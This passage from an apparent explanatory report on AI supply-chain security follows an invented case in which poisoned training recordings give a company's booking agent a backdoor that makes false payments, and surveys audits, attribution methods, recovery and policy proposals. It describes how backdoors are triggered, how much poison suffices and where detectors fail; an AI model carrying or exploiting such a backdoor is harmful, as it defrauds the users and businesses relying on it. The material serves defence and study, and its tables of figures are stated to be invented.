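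This match is strong evidence, but the same attacker could also have altered the template or the weights. Finding no match would not have shown that the recordings were clean, because a trigger can be a topic or a situation instead of a fixed phrase. To find the cause, the engineers change one part at a time and replay the job. The results below are invented.

| Version of the agent | False payments in 20 replays |
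|---|---|
| As deployed | 17 |
| With the original developer's template | 16 |
| Before quantization | 17 |
| Original developer's weights, same fine-tuning data | 15 |
| Repackager's weights, fine-tuned without the 120 recordings | 0 |

The payments stop only when the engineers remove the 120 recordings. They keep the other 7,880 because an agent that had never learned to make payments would pass this test even if it had a backdoor.

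Changing one part at a time can still lead engineers to the wrong conclusion. If the template and the recordings each contained a complete backdoor with the same trigger, replacing either would leave the other working, and both would seem harmless. If the repackager's weights contained a payload that fine-tuning activates, changing the fine-tuning data might stop the payments, and the engineers could blame a harmless dataset. Testing every combination would reveal both problems. Two versions each of the base weights, data, template and precision give 16 combinations, but these require only four training runs, one for each pairing of base weights and data.

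Tests of earlier checkpoints can also be misleading. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent barely worked until the agent was fine-tuned on clean data, so someone who compared the versions before and after that step might blame the fine-tuning data instead of the pretraining data. A fairer comparison would put each checkpoint through the same clean fine-tuning before testing it. Hu and colleagues also ran their whole process on unpoisoned data, once for each model size, and the planted command never appeared. A control like this helps rule out the training process itself as the cause.

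### An audit in order

The table sets out an audit that Quillbrook could run before launch and repeat after each change. It starts with comparisons that take little effort and ends with tests of the complete agent.

| Step | Question | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | Where did each file and dataset come from? | Hashes, signatures, download records | Replace anything of unknown origin |
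| 2. Compare | What did the repackager change? | Differences from the original weights and template | Explain each change or use the original |
| 3. Check the data | Do any examples contain an action the task didn't need? | Payments, outgoing messages and source websites | Set aside every example from a suspect source |
| 4. Test after fine-tuning | Did training make the agent easier to hijack? | The same tasks and injections before and after | Reject the new version if attacks succeed much more often |
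| 5. Test after conversion | Did quantization change its behaviour? | The same tests at full and reduced precision | Use another conversion, or investigate the weights |
| 6. Test as deployed | Does the complete agent act safely? | The real template, tools and settings, with fake payments | Launch, restrict permissions or delay |
| 7. Watch in use | Has the agent done something its user didn't ask for? | Full logs of what it read and did | Suspend the risky action and investigate |

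A finding at any step is a reason to repeat the earlier steps. For example, if the agent sends an odd message only after quantization, the engineers should return to step 2 and examine how the repackager's weights round. If they find a strange line in the template, they can search the recordings for its words.

Step 7 requires a record of the agent's normal behaviour. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which software functions a model calls during training and testing, then looking for unusual calls later. This could expose an agent that suddenly opens a network connection, but it would probably miss Quillbrook's false deposit, which used the normal payment tool.

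Passing step 3 is only weak evidence that the data is clean. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poison. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, an attacker would need to plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training data, to get that many documents past the filter. The estimate assumes that 250 documents would be enough even for a model far larger than any tested, but it shows why Banerjee and Aarne also want automatic tests of the model at every checkpoint.

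NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that agencies from eight countries released in March 2026, recommends keeping outside data on isolated systems until it passes automated tests. It also suggests training several models on different datasets or subsets and investigating any component that makes the results diverge. This comparison resembles Quillbrook's replacement tests but would happen before anything went wrong. According to the guidance, the extra cost may not be practical for lower-risk uses.

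### Combining weak warnings

Audits often produce several weak warnings instead of one clear answer. Auditors can combine these warnings with Bayes' rule, using the likelihood ratio of each one. This ratio is the chance that the warning appears if the agent has a backdoor, divided by the chance that it appears if the agent is clean.

Suppose that 1% of agents built like Quillbrook's have a backdoor, and its audit produces three warnings. All the figures are invented.

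| Warning | Chance if backdoored | Chance if clean | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts an odd payment in testing | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| An unusual phrase recurs in the recordings | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| A scanner flags the weights | 60% | 10% | 6 |

A 1% probability is the same as odds of 1 to 99. If the warnings are independent, meaning that one tells nothing about the others once it is known whether the agent has a backdoor, their ratios multiply:

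new odds = (1/99) × 5 × 4 × 6 ≈ 1.21

probability = 1.21 / (1 + 1.21) ≈ 55%

No single warning would raise the probability above 6%. The result depends just as much on the starting probability, and nobody knows the true share of agents with backdoors. If the starting probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, the same warnings together would raise it to only 11%.

Suppose one booking site has an unusual layout that confuses agents and also fills the recordings with a repeated phrase. Among agents that attempt an odd payment, the phrase might then recur in 40% of clean ones, the same rate as in backdoored ones. Its likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1, and the probability that the agent is backdoored would fall from 55% to 23%. If all three warnings had the same cause, they would count as roughly one warning, and the probability would be about 6%.

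This could change what Quillbrook should do. If pausing payments for checks costs £1,500 and would prevent a £20,000 loss if there is a backdoor, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a backdoor is above 7.5%. Quillbrook should therefore pause payments if the probability is 23%, but not if it is 6%.

A warning from a detector that flags nearly everything is weak evidence of an attack. Watch the Weights, as Boisvert and colleagues calibrated it, flagged every attack on their tool-use agent and 97% of harmless tasks. A warning therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.97, or about 1.03. If Quillbrook's scanner had those rates, its warning would raise a probability of 1% to 1.03%, and one of 54.8% to 55.5%. The absence of a warning would suggest that a task was harmless, but only 3% of harmless tasks would go unflagged.

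### Tracing behaviour back to training examples

Investigators who have a bad output but no phrase to search for can try training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. Banerjee and Aarne list as an open problem whether defenders who know the bad behaviour can reliably find the examples responsible, but they consider this easier than filtering out every kind of poison in advance.

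The influence function, an older tool, estimates how an output would change if a single example counted for slightly less in training. But poisoned examples work as a group, and the effect of each can be too small to measure. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested the tool on a small image classifier, where its precision (the share of flagged examples that really were poisoned) and recall (the true positive rate) were both below 69%. On a larger dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

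One method for tracing a model's mistake to poisoned training data sorts the training examples into clusters by their effect on the weights. It then makes the model "unlearn" a cluster, which approximates a model that never trained on it. If the model still makes the mistake, that cluster probably didn't cause it, so the method sets it aside and divides the remaining examples again, until only the suspected poison is left. In tests on six kinds of attack against image and malware classifiers, precision was above 98.4% and recall above 96.8%. High precision matters because a false match could lead to a false accusation.

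The method requires the model, all the training data and the exact input that set off the attack. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that it worked less well on unbalanced data, which has far more examples of some kinds than others.

For language models, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. Methods that compared gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. A method that also used the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. However, the trigger was a fixed prefix, so anyone who spotted it could have found the same examples with a text search.

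In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied a case where text search would not help. Training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The team measured how closely the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 similar secure ones matched the gradients of the model's harmful answers. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one matched more closely 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model.

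Even if the method matched the better figure on Quillbrook's recordings, it would only narrow the search. On average, about 1,060 of the 7,880 clean recordings would still rank above each of the 120 poisoned ones. Adding up the scores for each website might help, since many weak scores from one site could together be convincing. *UTrace* (2024) similarly traces poison to the data's owner instead of to single examples.

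Speed is no longer the main obstacle to auditing fine-tuning data. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight data-centre chips, partly by calculating gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. Pretraining data is much harder to audit. *STRIDE* (2026) reports tests on models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, trained on 18.2 billion tokens, while the largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 830 times as much text.

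No attribution method is clearly best, either. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a benchmark on which no method led across all the tasks. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. Quillbrook should therefore start with a keyword search, which takes little compute, and treat high attribution scores as grounds for suspecting a training example. Retraining without the suspect examples would provide stronger evidence.

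Investigators don't need gradients if the bad text is in a document collection that the system consults. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported. It retrieves the documents most relevant to the question and asks a language model whether each one led to the wrong answer. It removes those the model flags and retrieves replacements until it has a full set of unflagged documents. This works even when the company can't see inside the model that answers the questions.

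All these methods require access to the data. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that someone auditing a downloaded model often has neither its training data nor a clean version for comparison, and that the attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples. If the backdoor had come from the original developer's pretraining, Quillbrook could have shown that the downloaded model was at fault but could not have found the documents responsible.

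### Recovering from a compromise

Quillbrook should return to the last version saved before the poison entered, using the training records to identify it. Tests can't reliably show when the poison entered, since an early checkpoint may look clean even if it is already poisoned. If the company trained on the customer-service conversations first and saved the result, it can restart from there. If it mixed the two datasets, it has to go back to the downloaded weights. In that case it might as well switch to the original developer's release, which removes the repackager as a possible source of trouble.

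The new training set should leave out everything from the three websites, including recordings without the phrase, because a partial clean-up may not be enough. If the engineers found 900 of 1,000 poisoned examples, the remaining 100 would be as many as Boisvert and colleagues needed to make a shop agent leak data almost every time. After retraining, Quillbrook has to quantize the model and repeat the audit from step 4.

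Some attacks require repairs beyond retraining or replacing the model. If a malicious runtime library planted the backdoor, the engineers must rebuild the training machine before they retrain. If the agent leaked passwords or ran a stranger's script, replacing the model will not undo the damage.

Quillbrook can afford to retrain because it only fine-tunes. Banerjee and Aarne warn that if a leading developer can't train away a backdoor from pretraining, it might have to restart the whole run, which they call "financially catastrophic".

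Rolling back also requires an earlier version to restore. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the lack of a rollback option among the weaknesses of deployed systems. Quillbrook would need to keep each version's template, settings and conversion software along with its weights. It should also check the agent's saved notes, because a note containing an attacker's instruction could mislead a clean model too.

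The agent's past output also needs to be reviewed. Quillbrook can check six weeks of payments against invoices and bank details. In Banerjee and Aarne's imagined attack on a coding model, the developer takes nine months to discover the backdoor. By then nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, and companies have to rewrite years of work.

Quillbrook had planned to train its next model on the agent's job records. The records containing the phrase are clearly unsafe, and the others may be too. Phantom Transfer showed that a model's ordinary-looking answers can pass on a hidden preference. Nobody has shown that such answers can teach a model to pay the wrong account, but six weeks of records are easy to replace, so it makes sense to exclude them all.

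Models derived from the bad one also remain suspect. The engineers can replace quantized copies with new ones made from the clean weights, but they would have to retrain any adapters. A student model that learned from the agent's output needs its own tests, because it may have learned the backdoor without sharing any weights with the original.

### Who holds the evidence

Quillbrook could solve its own case because the poison was in data it had downloaded. In other cases, the evidence may be spread among several organisations.

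| Organisation | Evidence it may hold | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Pretraining data, checkpoints, filter records | How customers changed and used the model |
| Dataset publisher | Original recordings, the sites its agent visited | Which companies trained on the data |
| Repackager | Conversion settings, original and altered files | The developer's training data |
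| Hub | Earlier file versions, upload times, account details | Private fine-tuning and use |
| Deployer | Fine-tuned weights, logs, payments, user complaints | Pretraining data, other victims' logs |

A victim of the Mir2k models might have only the final template, while the hub's file history could show that the attacker replaced it after publication. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that spreading the work across many organisations makes it hard to decide who is responsible for a failure. These organisations may also have reasons to withhold evidence, since a deployer's logs contain customers' details and a developer may regard its data filters as trade secrets.

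### Official guidance and proposals

The eight-country guidance addresses part of this problem through contracts. It advises organisations to make suppliers report incidents when they discover them, to keep an inventory of AI components and to maintain a response plan for the AI supply chain. Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards* describes earlier joint guidance with ten recommendations for protecting AI data. Both sets of guidance are useful to a company like Quillbrook, but a small customer may not be able to impose terms on the publisher of a free model.

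The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) argues that existing security practice covers many AI data risks but leaves at least two gaps: filtering poisoned data and protecting neural networks against backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne focus their proposals on these gaps, calling for voluntary NIST standards with three levels of protection, new government research programmes, attack exercises and a centre for sharing information.

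The proposed exercises are modeled on Eligible Receiver 97, in which a US government team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. Intelligence teams would try to break into AI developers' systems, and specialist companies would try to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two developers would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, the government could require developers with large federal contracts to participate.

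Banerjee and Aarne separate the two exercises because few people are expert in both break-ins and model training. This is practical, but it leaves the connection between stages untested. The poisoning teams would start with whatever access the organisers gave them, so the results would not show how often a real break-in provides that access, or whether clues from the break-in would help defenders find the poison. Banerjee and Aarne also say they don't know how to test pretraining poison, which has to survive all later training. A combined exercise that follows a small model from public data to deployed agent could cover some of this at modest cost.

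The sharing centre is still largely a proposal. The US government's AI Action Plan called for one, but according to Banerjee and Aarne, the plan's version covers critical industries that use AI and omits the companies that develop it. They propose including five leading developers, four cloud companies and four national-security agencies. They also want legal protection for companies that share details of poisoning attacks, since existing exemptions from competition law may not cover such sharing.

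In February 2026, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no completion date for the planned AI information-sharing centre, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the government would bring AI developers and essential services together to share information on vulnerabilities. In November, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) noted that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts said this could hamper the agency's work with infrastructure operators.

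Legal protection for companies that report attacks remains uncertain. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) says that on 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but adopted no rule. The 2015 law that protects some sharing of cyber-threat information is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes a new government council that lacks the liability protection its predecessor offered. CISA's (2025) playbook for sharing information about AI security is voluntary.

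Banerjee and Aarne's proposed membership also leaves out model hubs, where most of the known 2026 attacks took place, as well as repackagers and small deployers. That reflects their focus on leading models, but Quillbrook would have no obvious way to tell other companies using the same recordings what it found. Quillbrook could still send the dataset's hash, the three web addresses, the trigger phrase and the account number to the hub and the firm that published the recordings. Other users could then check their own copies, and Quillbrook would not have to reveal any customer's order.
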